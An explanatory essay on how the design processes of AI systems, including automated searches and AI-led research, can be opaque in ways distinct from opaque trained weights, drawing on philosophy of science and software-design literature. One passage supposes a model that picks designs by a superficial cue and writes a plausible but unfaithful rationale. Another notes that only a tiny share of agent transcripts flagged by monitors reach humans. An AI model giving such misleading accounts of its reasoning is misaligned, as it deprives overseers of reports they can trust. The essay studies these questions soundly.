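# Opacity of AI Design Processes and Opacity of Trained Weights

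## How AI systems are designed, by people and by search

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers write down the form of the function and a procedure for adjusting the weights, and a computer runs that procedure on many examples until the function gives useful outputs. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks with billions of weights. Experts can inspect every weight and still be unable to explain why the network gave a particular answer. When software also does the designing, the design itself can be hard to explain. A company may own a network whose layout or training procedure was selected through a long series of tests, while nobody there can explain why it has that form. Opaque weights and an opaque design process can occur together or separately, and distinguishing them requires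 some knowledge of how networks are made.

### From design process to behaviour

A network that reads handwritten digits is small enough to follow from end to end. Its input is a picture of 28 by 28 pixels, which makes 784 brightness values. A first layer turns these into 32 intermediate numbers, a second layer turns the 32 into ten scores, one per digit, and the highest score is the network's answer. In symbols:

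h = max(0, W₁x + b₁)

s = W₂h + b₂

Here x is the picture, h is the 32 intermediate numbers and s is the ten scores. The operation max(0, ·) replaces negative numbers with zero. W₁, b₁, W₂ and b₂ hold the weights. W₁ has 784 × 32 = 25,088 of them, W₂ has 320, and b₁ and b₂ together have 42, for a total of 25,450.

This arrangement of layers, connections and operations is the network's architecture, and it leaves all 25,450 values blank. Filling them takes an optimizer, the rule that changes the weights during training. A simple and common one is:

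w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

The loss L measures how wrong the network's scores are on a batch of examples. The derivative is how fast L would rise if the weight w rose slightly, so the rule moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate η sets how far. The remaining choices make up the training recipe, which covers the labelled pictures, the loss, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. Suppose the recipe specifies 60,000 pictures in batches of 100, and ten passes. The architecture, optimizer and recipe are all designs in the sense used here, and for this network all three fit on a page of code.

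The design process is the steps someone took to arrive at that page. A person might copy the two-layer form from a textbook, try 16, 32 and 64 intermediate numbers, see little gain past 32 and settle on 32. In training, the computer then starts from random weights and applies the optimizer's rule 6,000 times, adjusting up to 25,450 numbers at each step. No person picks any of the values. The network's behaviour is whatever the finished function computes from a new picture. No line of code deals specifically with 4s and 9s, so a designer who wants the network to stop confusing them usually changes the design or the data and trains it again.

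People (or a search) make the design choices, the design records document them, and the rest of the process is arithmetic. This is even more true of the largest systems. According to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the abilities of modern AI come mostly from training a predictor on a very large body of data, and the techniques engineers add afterwards mainly bring out those abilities. The company tracks this stage with one number, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text kept out of training. Its logarithm fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4 and has since dropped below 0.8. Skill in mathematics and cybersecurity emerged as it fell, and OpenAI concedes that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which value. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin,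 Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes a similar observation from Judge, Nitzberg and Russell that designers do not write a system's behaviour into its program code.

At that scale, the distinction between choosing and computing also becomes a little less clear. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how AI companies use language models to filter training data and to grade answers during training. One participant had used his company's internal tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for training future models. In both cases, an existing network determines many small details of how the next one is trained. People also sometimes step in after a run has started. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that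 supervising a large training run involves rules of thumb and interventions on the fly, so the run may differ from the written recipe.

### The search loop

People already design AI systems in a loop. Chan and colleagues divide AI research into coming up with ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results, and the analysis leads to the next ideas. An automated search runs this loop as a program.

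Suppose the designer of the digit network considers one, two or three intermediate layers; 16, 32, 64 or 128 numbers in each; two possible operations between layers; two optimizers; and five learning rates. The search space is then the set of 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 5 = 240 possible designs. A proposer first picks candidates from this set at random. An evaluator trains each candidate and scores it, in this case by its share of correct answers on pictures not used in training. Selection keeps the best candidates, for example the top ten. The proposer then makes new candidates by changing one choice in each survivor, and the loop repeats until the money or time runs out. The search returns the best-scoring design and, if someone saved it, its lineage, which is the record of the earlier candidates it came from.

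This search loop does not require the proposer to give reasons for its choices. If the proposer mutates designs at random, there is no reason behind any particular change. If it is a small network that has learned from earlier scores which choices tend to score well, whatever guides it is in its weights. Only a language model can explain its proposals in words, and those explanations may be inaccurate.

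Searches have taken three main forms. In neural architecture search, an algorithm assembles networks from a set of layers and connections that people have written. In program evolution, an algorithm mutates short pieces of code, such as an optimizer's update rule, and keeps the variants that train networks better. The most recent form uses agents, which are language models that can operate tools on their own. An agent reads earlier results, proposes a change, writes the code for it and runs the experiment. ASI-Arch, a 2025 system, searches for new architectures this way.

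The practical difference is how much people decide beforehand. A person could list all 240 designs for the digit network before the search starts and would recognise any of them at the end, but nobody can list every program that an agent might write.

### Scoring candidates on small runs

Evaluating candidates uses most of the computing power in the loop. Proposing a candidate takes between a fraction of a second and several minutes, but scoring it requires training a network. This is hardly a problem for the digit network, but a full run of a leading language model occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, and no company can afford 240 such runs to compare 240 designs. Searches therefore score candidates using a smaller version of the network, a fraction of the data, or a run that stops early.

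Full training of the digit network makes ten passes over 60,000 pictures, so a single pass over 6,000 of them takes a hundredth of the computation. If all 240 candidates need about the same amount of computation, the search can score them all with the equivalent of 2.4 full runs. It can then fully train the best five and choose among those, for a total of 7.4 full runs instead of 240.

Testing designs on short runs works only if they rank in roughly the same order as on long runs, and sometimes they don't. A high learning rate often lowers the loss quickly in the first pass and then keeps overshooting, while a lower rate starts slowly but ends with a lower loss. A search that stops every run after one pass can discard the lower rate, and its records won't show the mistake because the search never did the long run that would have exposed it. Comparing network sizes on a small dataset can cause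 a similar error. With 6,000 pictures, a network with 128 intermediate numbers may do no better than one with 16, even if it would do clearly better with 60,000.

Small tests are noisy too. If a candidate's true accuracy is 95% and the evaluator tests it on 1,000 pictures, the measured score will typically differ from that by about 0.7 percentage points (the square root of 0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000). If the evaluator tests 240 equally good candidates, each on a fresh set of 1,000 pictures, the luckiest will score nearly 97%. Without a second test, a search cannot distinguish that candidate from a real improvement.

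Human researchers also rely on small runs to limit cost. But they usually have some idea of why a change should help, which gives them a reason, good or bad, to expect the gain to carry over to a full-size model. A search that stores only scores provides no such reason, so finding out whether the gain carries over requires the larger run.

Some evaluators may come to judge designs without training them. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment by Wen and colleagues (2025) in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. A prediction takes very little compute compared with a training run. But relying on such predictions would mean that the output of a trained network, whose own weights are unreadable, determines which designs are tested.

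### How much of the work AI systems do now

Toner and colleagues distinguish between research scientists and research engineers at AI companies. The scientists form hypotheses, choose experiments, interpret odd results and allocate computing power, while the engineers write code, watch runs, fix bugs and build datasets. Scientists do most of what counts as the design process. At the time of the July 2025 workshop, AI systems seemed most useful for the engineers' work, especially coding.

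The most specific figure since then comes from *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published in September 2026. It reports that the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" was 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. The figure comes from the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which rates tasks on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop, as Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of a task under close human direction. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above.

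"Leads" is AL4, defined in the wording that Bodkin and colleagues quote as "completing most of the task end to end from a high-level ask", with a human who supervises, corrects course and approves the outputs. For instance, if a researcher asked for a better learning-rate schedule, Claude would pick the candidates, write the code, run the comparisons and recommend a winner, and the researcher would sign off. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the definition doesn't require the human to understand the result. That seems right, and it means that a model can do most of the design work while a person still formally makes the decision. Claude had not reached AL5 in any area that Anthropic measured. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an AI system at that level would find a problem, work out what to do about it, build and test a solution and deploy it, all without human involvement.

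For the index, Anthropic measured its own work from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models as the raters. Business Today reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* that the company acknowledges the risk in having AI systems evaluate AI work and the lack of any standard method. The records would omit guidance that a researcher gave in conversation and never wrote down, and this omission would inflate Claude's share. A bias that stayed constant from February to August would distort the level of that share more than its rise, so the growth is probably the more reliable finding. The 26% covers all research and development, including bug fixes and data work, so it does not give the share of architectures or training recipes that Claude chose.

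An outside assessment followed in November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which the evaluator had deep access to the company. According to a summary on the website Globaia, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and METR guessed that AI accounted for some 80% of the speed-up. Most of that came from AI helping researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though staff spoke of "signs of life". This is compatible with the 26%, since Claude can complete many tasks from start to finish while people still settle the central questions of a training run. Outsiders can test the conclusion only to a limited extent, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public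 information, and METR discloses that the company removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative.

The volume of work also limits how much of it people can follow. According to Raj, around 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. Automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those reach a human. The monitors look for dangerous actions, so even those 50 may reveal nothing about why one design beat another. Human review of code has become the bottleneck inside the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, has described a series of steps in AI adoption. Bodkin and colleagues report that he places the company at step 3 and "pushing toward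 4". At step 4, Claude starts most of the agents, and people state what they want and check in when something goes wrong.

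## What it means for weights, training or a design process to be opaque

In 2009, the philosopher Paul Humphreys defined opacity relative to a person and a time. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, calls this the earliest and most frequently cited definition. A process is epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if X does not know, at t, all of its "epistemically relevant elements", which roughly means everything X would need to know to rely on the result. For example, a researcher who chooses a learning-rate schedule after a week of tests knows why she chose it, but her colleague does not, and in two years she may have forgotten. A process is essentially opaque to X if X could never know all of those elements, given what kind of being X is.

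The schedule is opaque to the colleague only until he asks about it, but training is harder to follow. Training the digit network involves up to 153 million weight changes (25,450 weights × 6,000 steps), and reading one per second without sleep would take nearly five years. For a large language model, reading them all would take far longer than a lifetime, so its training is essentially opaque to any human, though it might not be to a machine. Humphreys considered the possibility of computer-based science that only AI systems could follow.

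The definition leaves open which elements are relevant, and Greif points out that this depends on what a person wants from the system. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, find a narrow and a broad reading in the literature on computer simulations. On the narrow reading, only the computer's own steps are relevant, while the broad reading includes the whole modelling process, including the choice of parameters. Only the broad reading covers the opacity of a design process, such as not knowing why someone gave the digit network 32 intermediate numbers.

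### Weights, training and code

Søgaard (2023), whose work Stein and Raidl discuss, uses two narrower terms for neural networks. A network is training-opaque if experts inspecting it cannot say how its training data produced its weights, and inference-opaque if they cannot say why it gives a certain output for a certain input. To find the causes of opacity, he starts with a model that people can follow, adds one property suspected of causing it, and asks whether they can still follow the model.

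Size alone can make a model inference-opaque, but not training-opaque. A simple spam filter, for example, stores how often each word appears in spam and in ordinary mail, and combines these frequencies into a verdict. Anyone can see why the filter flagged a message if it tracks only six words. But when it tracks a million, its verdict on a long message may combine hundreds of small contributions, and the filter is inference-opaque because no short list of words explains the verdict. Each stored number is still easy to explain. A value is 0.9, for instance, because the word appeared in 90 of 100 spam messages.

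A network's training can be opaque even when its weights are not. The output of a network with only two weights is easy to work out by hand, but if an optimizer adjusted those weights over thousands of small, shuffled batches, each final value depends on all the examples and their order, which the program may not have recorded. Step-by-step training like this is opaque for a network of any size, unless every order is guaranteed to lead to the same result. The digit network has both opaque weights and opaque training.

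Stein and Raidl add learning opacity, which is a lack of understanding of how the weights behave during training. Their term covers more than the link from data to weights: why a run converges quickly, slowly or not at all, for example, or what kind of solution it ends in. Lack of access is not the problem, because a researcher with the code, settings and data has a complete description of the process. A formula from population biology shows how little that can help:

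x ← 4x(1 − x)

Anyone can read the one-line rule, which contains no randomness, but almost nobody could predict its results without doing the arithmetic. Ten repetitions give about 0.530 when starting from 0.51 and about 0.996 when starting from 0.52. Neural network training can be similarly sensitive to small changes. Stein and Raidl describe an experiment by Koh and Liang in which a change to one training image, too small to see, flipped the network's predictions for 16 of 30 test images.

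They trace learning opacity to training's sensitivity to the starting weights and the data, and to feedback between each weight and all the others. Since training could not work as it does without these, they suspect that some of the opacity is irreducible. That may be too pessimistic about coarse questions, such as whether a run will converge, which people could find reliable rules for answering without tracking every weight.

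The program that runs a model can also be opaque. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes functional transparency (knowing which algorithm a program carries out), structural transparency (knowing how the code carries it out) and run transparency (knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular machine with particular data). A person can have any one of these without the others. For example, someone who understands every line of a telescope's software may not know that a cosmic ray flipped a bit in the computer's memory during last night's run.

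Creel observes in a footnote that machine learning involves at least two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that is learned, and invites others to subdivide the scheme further. Design processes seem to need such a subdivision. An engineer could have all three types of transparency about an optimizer by knowing its update rule, understanding its code and having a full log of a training run. The engineer could still not know why the rule multiplies a running average by 0.9 rather than 0.8.

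### A definition of design-process opacity

In symbols, a search has a search space A, an evaluator E, a proposer P and a budget b, and when b runs out it returns whichever of the candidates d₁, …, dₙ scored highest:

d* = the dᵢ for which E(dᵢ) is largest

As a working definition, the design process is opaque to a person X at a time t if X cannot explain why the design d* was chosen rather than some other design d′, except by saying that d* scored higher.

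Suppose d* is the digit network with 32 intermediate numbers and d′ is the same network with 64. Saying that d* was chosen over d′ because it scored 97.1% against 96.9% only reports the scores. A reason would be that there were only 6,000 training pictures, too few for the larger network to make use of its extra numbers. That reason may be wrong, but it can be tested, because it implies that d′ could score higher than d* with more pictures.

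If P never proposed d′, there is no score to cite either, only the fact that the search did not reach it. If d′ lies outside A, somebody left it out, perhaps for a good reason. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for rules by which software agents learn from rewards. The search's designers explicitly excluded the field's standard mechanisms because they wanted unusual algorithms. So there is a clear answer to why the search didn't choose a standard mechanism, even if there is none to why it chose one unusual rule over another. The degree of opacity in this sense depends on how many of the questions that matter to X have an answer.

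Researchers have made similar complaints for years. *AutoML* (2019), a survey of automated machine learning, discusses BlockQNN, a search method that assembles networks from blocks. When two blocks each output a list of numbers, a network can join the lists, so that (1, 2) and (3, 4) become (1, 2, 3, 4), or add them, which gives (4, 6). BlockQNN tended to join them, and the survey says it is unclear why. It adds that such results are usually explained in hindsight. *Automated Deep Learning* (2021) urges researchers to check separately whether the search algorithm and the model it produces are explainable.

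The closest published statement is probably in *From Performance to Understanding* (van Stein, Kononova and Bäck, 2025). They complain that when language models invent optimisation algorithms, people seldom learn what makes a new algorithm good, which of its parts are responsible, or how its design relates to the problem it solves. These questions are about the product, and people could answer them long after the search ended. A good answer to "why does it work?" would often also answer "why d* rather than d′?"

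Knowing which components matter is less helpful than it seems, because it doesn't explain why they improve the design. Engineers usually identify these components by ablation, which means removing a component and testing again, but this only gives them the score of one more design. Creel makes a similar point about a political science model in which a strong economy predicts that the governing party will be re-elected. The correlation is fairly robust, but scholars do not accept it as a satisfying theory until they know what produces it.

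### Four ways to end up without an answer

Sometimes a design process is opaque because nobody kept or shared a record of it. *Automated Deep Learning* notes that the publication on NASNet, a well-known network found by search, did reasonably well on reproducibility but came without public scripts for the search itself. According to *AutoML*, most search studies also leave out the random seed, which fixes all of a program's random choices, although experiments had shown that it plays an important role. Outsiders then have the design but cannot retrace how the search arrived at it. This kind of opacity is the easiest to prevent, since it only requires storing the records and being willing to publish them.

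In other cases, the record exists but is too long to read. A search that tries 5,000 programs of 200 lines each produces a million lines of code, not counting scores and error messages. Creel objects to calling a process transparent just because a person could in principle check each step, since checking them all might take longer than a human lifetime. A summary can help if readers can trust the person or system that wrote it.

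A complete record can also contain no reasons, because there were none to record. DiscoRL, a Google DeepMind project (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025, *disco rl*), is a clear example. In reinforcement learning, a software agent acts in an environment such as a video game, receives rewards and changes its weights to earn more. People normally write the update rule for those changes as equations, but DiscoRL uses a second neural network, the meta-network, instead. The meta-network starts with random weights, so its update rule is random at first. Many agents learn with it, each in its own environment, and the system computes how to adjust the meta-network so that the agents would do better. After enough rounds, the rule matched or outperformed leading human-designed rules on several benchmarks.

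The team made the process deterministic and saved its state at intervals, so anyone with the code and enough computing power could reproduce it exactly. Few design processes are better documented. But the record shows only numbers changing in whatever direction improved the agents' results. At no point did anyone or anything compare two rules and have a reason to prefer one. To learn why the final rule works, researchers have to run new experiments on it.

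Finally, a record can give many reasons that are unreliable. *Large Language Models as a Universal Searcher for Open-World Automated Machine Learning* (2026) responds to the criticism that search agents give little rationale for their choices. It trains a language model, Qwen3-8B, to pick the best design from a list and write out its reasoning. One part of the reward is for picking the right design, and the other is for giving a complete reasoning process and an answer in the right format. Neither part measures whether the written reasoning led to the choice. A model that picked the best design using a superficial cue and then wrote a plausible rationale would earn the full reward.

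Human researchers also sometimes present an explanation they thought of after seeing the results as the idea they set out to test. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (2019) takes its title from the name for this practice, "HARKing" (hypothesising after the results are known). It warns that HARKing is a danger in automated machine learning, partly because so many papers lack ablations.

### Understanding the process and reading the product

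An opaque design process can produce a readable product, and people can build an unreadable one for good reasons. The table below gives a real case of each combination. "Product" means whatever the process produces for use, and it counts as readable if a skilled person can follow how it produces its results.

| | Product readable | Product not readable |
|---|---|---|
| Design process understood | A range for a network's random starting weights (Glorot and Bengio) | The cosmology programs CLASS and CAMB |
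| Design process not understood | Learning rules evolved as code (*RLDISCOVER*) | DiscoRL's update rule |

The range of a network's random starting weights is a small design choice with a stated reason. Glorot and Bengio (2010), whose experiments Stein and Raidl report, studied networks whose neurons apply functions such as tanh, a curve that is steep near zero and nearly flat further out. Its slope is 1 at an input of 0 and about 0.01 at an input of 3. Each weight's update is proportional to this slope, so a weight feeding a neuron at 3 moves about a hundred times more slowly than it would at 0. If a much wider range makes many neurons start out there, training may be very slow or fail. With tanh, the choice of starting weights made a difference of up to 12% in test error. The choice of range can therefore be explained by the effect of slope on training, as well as by test results.

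CLASS and CAMB are large packages that physicists use to model the universe. Their developers can presumably give a physical reason for most of what the programs compute, but a codebase of that size is hard to map accurately even for experts. Creel reports that the packages contained errors the field had not noticed until scientists on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same model through both and compared the results. A neural network whose architecture people chose for good reasons belongs in the same category if we count the trained weights as the product of the design process.

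Both searches in the bottom row look for reinforcement-learning rules. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) starts from three standard algorithms. A language model edits their code, and the search keeps the edits that do well in training runs. The resulting rules are programs that people can read, and independent searches found the same mechanisms, such as targets that change as training progresses. Finding them repeatedly makes it less likely that any one of them was selected by luck. It doesn't explain why they work, but someone reading the code can form a hypothesis and test it.

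Nobody can read DiscoRL's rule in this way. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, describes it as a learned "teacher" that takes in an agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and outputs the action probabilities and predictions that the agent should move towards. The computation in between is encoded in the meta-network's weights. Oh and colleagues studied the rule afterwards and found that its predictions identify upcoming events such as large rewards. This finding tells us something about the product, but it does not give us an equation. Gaspard has also tried replacing the 103 games used to discover one version of the rule with sixteen randomly generated neural networks that act as environments. It remains unclear whether this can yield a competitive rule. If it did, people could no longer look at the games to guess what the search had favoured.

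### Testing the definition on ordinary cases

A hyperparameter sweep is a good test of whether the definition is too broad. Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that someone fixes before training. Suppose an engineer trains the digit network with five learning rates and keeps 0.1 because it scored best. If that is all she knows, her choice is opaque under the definition, but "opaque" seems too strong a word for such a simple comparison.

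But she can usually also see that the scores rise as the rate increases to 0.1 and then fall, and she knows that high rates overshoot. This gives her a reason to prefer 0.1 to 1.0, though probably not to 0.09. She understands the design except for the exact value of one number. Stein and Raidl observe that people who build networks often have to guess their settings and then fine-tune them by trial and error, so mild opacity of this kind must be very common. The opacity is greater when the table has 240 rows and five interacting choices, and greater still when the entries are programs.

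Human trial and error is a harder case. People can also choose designs because they scored well, so a definition that counted only automated searches would depend on whether a machine did the searching rather than on what people know, which is the question here. Oh and colleagues describe the usual way of making reinforcement-learning algorithms as laborious trial and error, guided by experiment, theory and intuition. Climate models are full of kludges, which Creel describes as local fixes with no theoretical motivation, added because they made the model work. The only reason a kludge uses one correction rather than another may be that the other one didn't work.

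The definition rightly counts such cases as opaque, but they occur less often in human design than in automated design. A colleague can usually get some reason from a person who tried 16, 32 and 64 intermediate numbers, but can get none from a random mutation. How much of an engineer's account is hindsight is an empirical question, and it could be a lot. If so, automating design would sacrifice less explanation than its critics suppose.

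AlphaEvolve is a different kind of test for the definition, because its users knowingly gave up some understanding of the search. It is a Google DeepMind system in which language models rewrite programs and an automatic scorer keeps the best. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) ran it in two modes on 67 mathematical problems, most of which involved finding an object with some extreme property.

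In search mode, AlphaEvolve evolves programs that look for a mathematical object. Each program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best object so far, and is scored on the best one it finds. One slow call to a language model can thus produce a program that searches millions of candidates with little computation. The final object often comes from a chain of specialised programs, some good at making large improvements early and others at refining the result later. These programs are hard to interpret. The team accepted this because the final object is still well defined and mathematicians can study it. In the case of the arithmetic Kakeya conjecture, studying the object inspired a paper by Terence Tao, a member of the team.

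In generalizer mode, the program has to construct the object for any size n, and the system scores it across a range of sizes. The hope is that the program will hit on a pattern that holds for all of them. The team used this mode on Kakeya sets, which are sets of points that contain a line in every direction. On a 3 × 3 grid that wraps around at the edges there are four directions, and the smallest such set has seven of the nine points. For three-dimensional grids with a side length p that is prime and leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a construction with

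p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points, which for p = 5 comes to 53 of the 125. This slightly refined the best earlier bound. AlphaEvolve also found a general Kakeya construction that a second AI system, Deep Think, proved correct and a third, AlphaProof, turned into a proof that a computer can check.

Both modes have an opaque design process. Language models proposed the changes, the scores determined which were kept, and nobody can explain beyond the scores why one line of programs survived and another died out. The modes differ mainly in that one returns a single object and the other a general recipe that people can prove things about. Even readable output can be hard to analyse. For the related problem of Nikodym sets in three dimensions, AlphaEvolve's first construction used surfaces so complicated that Deep Think had difficulty analysing them. The mathematicians simplified the construction by hand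 and ended up with a better one.

The trade was reasonable because whether a Kakeya set contains a line in every direction doesn't depend on how the set was produced. The trade is harder to justify for an optimizer. People can study its update rule just as closely, but they want to know how it will perform in future training runs.

### Is training just another search?

One objection to distinguishing opaque training from an opaque design process is that training is also a search. Stein and Raidl describe it as a search for the network with the lowest average error on the training data. The search space is every possible setting of the weights, the proposer is the optimizer, the evaluator is the loss, and the budget is the number of steps. Training arrives at one set of weights rather than another because it gave a lower loss. On this view, design-process opacity is training opacity one level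 up and doesn't need a separate term.

The formal part of this is right, because the definition doesn't depend on whether the search returns an architecture or a list of weights. Training even has a slight advantage over random mutation, since the derivative of the loss gives a reason for each step.

Design opacity and training opacity are distinct, because either can occur without the other. The digit network with a textbook architecture is training-opaque, but its design is transparent because the textbook explains the architecture. The reverse happens if the spam filter may use only 5 of 40 candidate words. There are 658,008 ways to choose them, and a search tries several thousand and keeps the set with the best score. The design process is opaque because nobody knows why that set beat the others. Training is still transparent, because it only involves counting and anyone can explain each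 of the filter's numbers from the data.

The two kinds of opacity also matter for different reasons. Weights belong to one trained network, but a design is reused with other data, at other sizes and by people who had no part in the search. Those people need to know when the design will stop working, and engineers have often been able to tell them, at least in part, as with the flat ends of the tanh curve. Nobody expects a rationale for an individual weight, but users of an unexplained design may lack guidance that they would previously have had.

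The objection is strongest for DiscoRL. Its update rule is a design, since people use it to train new agents, but it is also a set of trained weights. For this rule, asking how training produced the weights is much the same as asking why the design process arrived at the rule. The two levels are distinct again when someone uses the rule to train an agent. The agent has its own weights, which are opaque in the ordinary way, and the procedure that produced them is also opaque.

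## The reasons behind a design and what is lost without them

Engineers call the reasons for a design choice its design rationale. A full rationale records what the choice is for, what the designers assumed, which alternatives they rejected and why, and which drawbacks they accepted. Werner Kunz and the design theorist Horst Rittel began the study of such records in 1970, with a notation that lists the open questions in a project, the possible answers to each, and the arguments for and against them. Software teams now often write just a short paragraph per decision. For the digit network, it could read:

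> We trained on 6,000 pictures and chose 32 intermediate numbers over 16 and 64. Accuracy was lower with 16. Going from 32 to 64 didn't improve it, we think because we had too few pictures to make use of the extra numbers. If we get many more pictures, 32 will probably be too few.

A table of scores from the same project would list three accuracies. Both the table and the paragraph support choosing 32, but a newcomer could learn only from the paragraph when to reconsider that choice.

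### Changing, reusing and retiring a design

Having more pictures would be a reason to change the digit network. Knowing the reasons behind a design also helps someone who wants to use part of it elsewhere. For example, Glorot and Bengio's range for starting weights keeps neurons away from the flat ends of the tanh curve. An engineer who knows this and replaces tanh with max(0, ·), which has a slope of 1 for every positive input, can see that the reason for the range no longer applies as it stands and that the range needs to be rechecked.

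People who know why a part is there can also tell when they can remove it. Some training programs multiply the loss by 1,024, compute the derivatives, and then divide them by 1,024 before updating the weights. These steps would cancel out in exact arithmetic, but one common 16-bit number format has no positive values below about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so a derivative of 10⁻⁸ is rounded to zero and its weight doesn't change. Multiplying by 1,024 raises the derivative to about 10⁻⁵, which the format can hold. A newer 16-bit format, bfloat16, can hold values as small as about 10⁻³⁸. An engineer who knows what the multiplication is for can usually delete it after switching to bfloat16, while one who doesn't will either leave it in or run experiments to find out whether it matters.

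### The argument in four steps

The case that automated design loses something valuable draws on several fields, and it can be put as four premises:

1. To use a design safely under new conditions, people need to know which conditions its advantage depends on.
2. When people design something, their reasons carry part of that knowledge.
3. A search returns a design and a score, without reasons.
4. Nobody can cheaply rebuild the missing reasons.

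If all four are true, handing design over to a search makes reuse riskier, or else more expensive.

The first premise is easier to see in symbols. Write E(d, c) for the score of design d under conditions c, such as the size of the network, the data and the length of training. A search on small runs shows that

E(d, c₀) > E(d′, c₀)

where c₀ is the small run. The person who wants to use d in a large run needs to know whether

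E(d, c₁) > E(d′, c₁)

where c₁ is the large run. The first can hold without the second, as with a high learning rate that wins only short runs. The two runs may differ in dozens of ways, and a reason helps by picking out the differences that matter, such as the number of pictures in the case of the digit network.

Premise 1 requires knowledge of the conditions, which people can acquire without knowing the reasons. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before pharmacologists worked out how it relieves pain, and they knew from long use whom it helped, at what dose, and who should avoid it. Popular optimizers have a similar record, because thousands of people have tried the default settings on their own problems and reported failures. A design that came out of a search last week has no such record. It can acquire one if people keep using it, but a company that replaces its training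 recipe with a newly found one every month may never use any recipe long enough to build one.

### Reasons written afterwards

Premise 2 assumes that human designers have reasons worth recording. The software engineers Parnas and Clements (1986) argued in *A rational design process* that developers never derive real software systematically, but that it is possible and worthwhile to document it as if they had.

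They list seven obstacles to a rational process. Clients don't know exactly what they want, for instance, and designers learn important facts only halfway through. By then they want to save as much finished work as possible, so they patch a design they would not have chosen if they had known the facts at the start. People also bring favourite ideas from earlier projects, or reuse old code because it is cheaper. Even the small examples in textbooks show what the author "wishes he had done, not what actually did happen".

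Parnas and Clements propose writing the documents that a rational process would have produced, and correcting them as the design changes. They compare this to mathematics, where the first proof of a theorem is often tortuous and mathematicians publish a simpler one found later. Readers want to know whether the theorem is true, and have little use for the story of its discovery. Similarly, a maintenance programmer wants to understand the program rather than retrace its development.

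This weakens the contrast between human designers and searches. If much of a human rationale is a reconstruction anyway, the lack of reasons at the moment of choice is not what makes a found design hard to reuse. The important thing is whether somebody can write a correct justification afterwards, and in principle someone could do that for a found design too. (A language model can write one in seconds, but whether it is reliable is a separate question.)

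However, in Parnas and Clements's scheme the designers write the documents themselves, and they know what the client asked for and what went wrong on the way. Parnas and Clements also insist on keeping one piece of real history. They record every alternative they considered and rejected, with the reasons for both, because they expect to wonder about their own decisions "months, weeks, or even hours later". A saved lineage is a similar record for a search, but it gives a score for each rejected candidate instead of a reason. If the score was low because of an unlucky random seed or a badly chosen learning rate, the record won't show that.

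Parnas and Clements support their advice with one case, a requirements document for the software of the A-7E military aircraft. Years after the software went into service, testers still used the document to choose their tests, and programmers used it to describe what a revision had to change and what it could not. This is encouraging, but the document came out of the same research programme that was promoting the method. It also records what the software had to do, not why its programmers built it in a particular way. People who run a search have a document of the first kind, since the evaluator is an exact record of what they asked for. The evaluator leaves out whatever they didn't think to score. A requirements document can have the same gap, though Parnas and Clements at least tell its writers to mark where information is missing.

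### Knowledge that stays with the designers

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur had a different worry about premise 2. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argued that the most important product of programming is the programmers' understanding of the program, which he called their theory of it. Someone who has this theory can explain how the program relates to the task it serves, justify each part, and see how to fit in an unplanned change. Naur thought that no set of documents could fully record this understanding.

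One of Naur's examples is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a machine. A second team wanted to extend it for a different computer. They had the code, full documentation that discussed the design at length, and advice from the original team. Even so, they several times proposed patches that would have spoiled the compiler's structure, while the original programmers saw at once how to get the same result within that structure. Other programmers later took over without that advice. Some years later, Naur found that the original structure was still visible, but a mass of additions had made it useless. He concluded that nobody can revive a program's theory from its documents alone, and that a new team may do better to throw the code away and solve the problem again.

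In Naur's view, human designers' reasons carry the knowledge needed to reuse a design, but much of that knowledge is lost when the designers change jobs. A company whose architects have all left may therefore be no better off than one that found its design by automated search. But before the architects leave, a newcomer can learn by working beside them, which is how Naur thought a theory is passed on. With a design found by search, there may never be anyone to learn from. Engineers then have to start from nothing, though they can still build up a theory of the design by working with it, as the second compiler team could have done eventually.

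Naur's conclusion is probably too pessimistic for the designs discussed here. He was writing about large programs with many interdependent parts, and his evidence was a couple of cases from experience, which is about as strong as the single case of the A-7E document. An optimizer's update rule may be five lines long, and several engineers could form a fairly good theory of it after a week of study, which they could not do for a compiler. His worry applies more to a training recipe that an agent has revised hundreds of times.

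### What a feature was selected for

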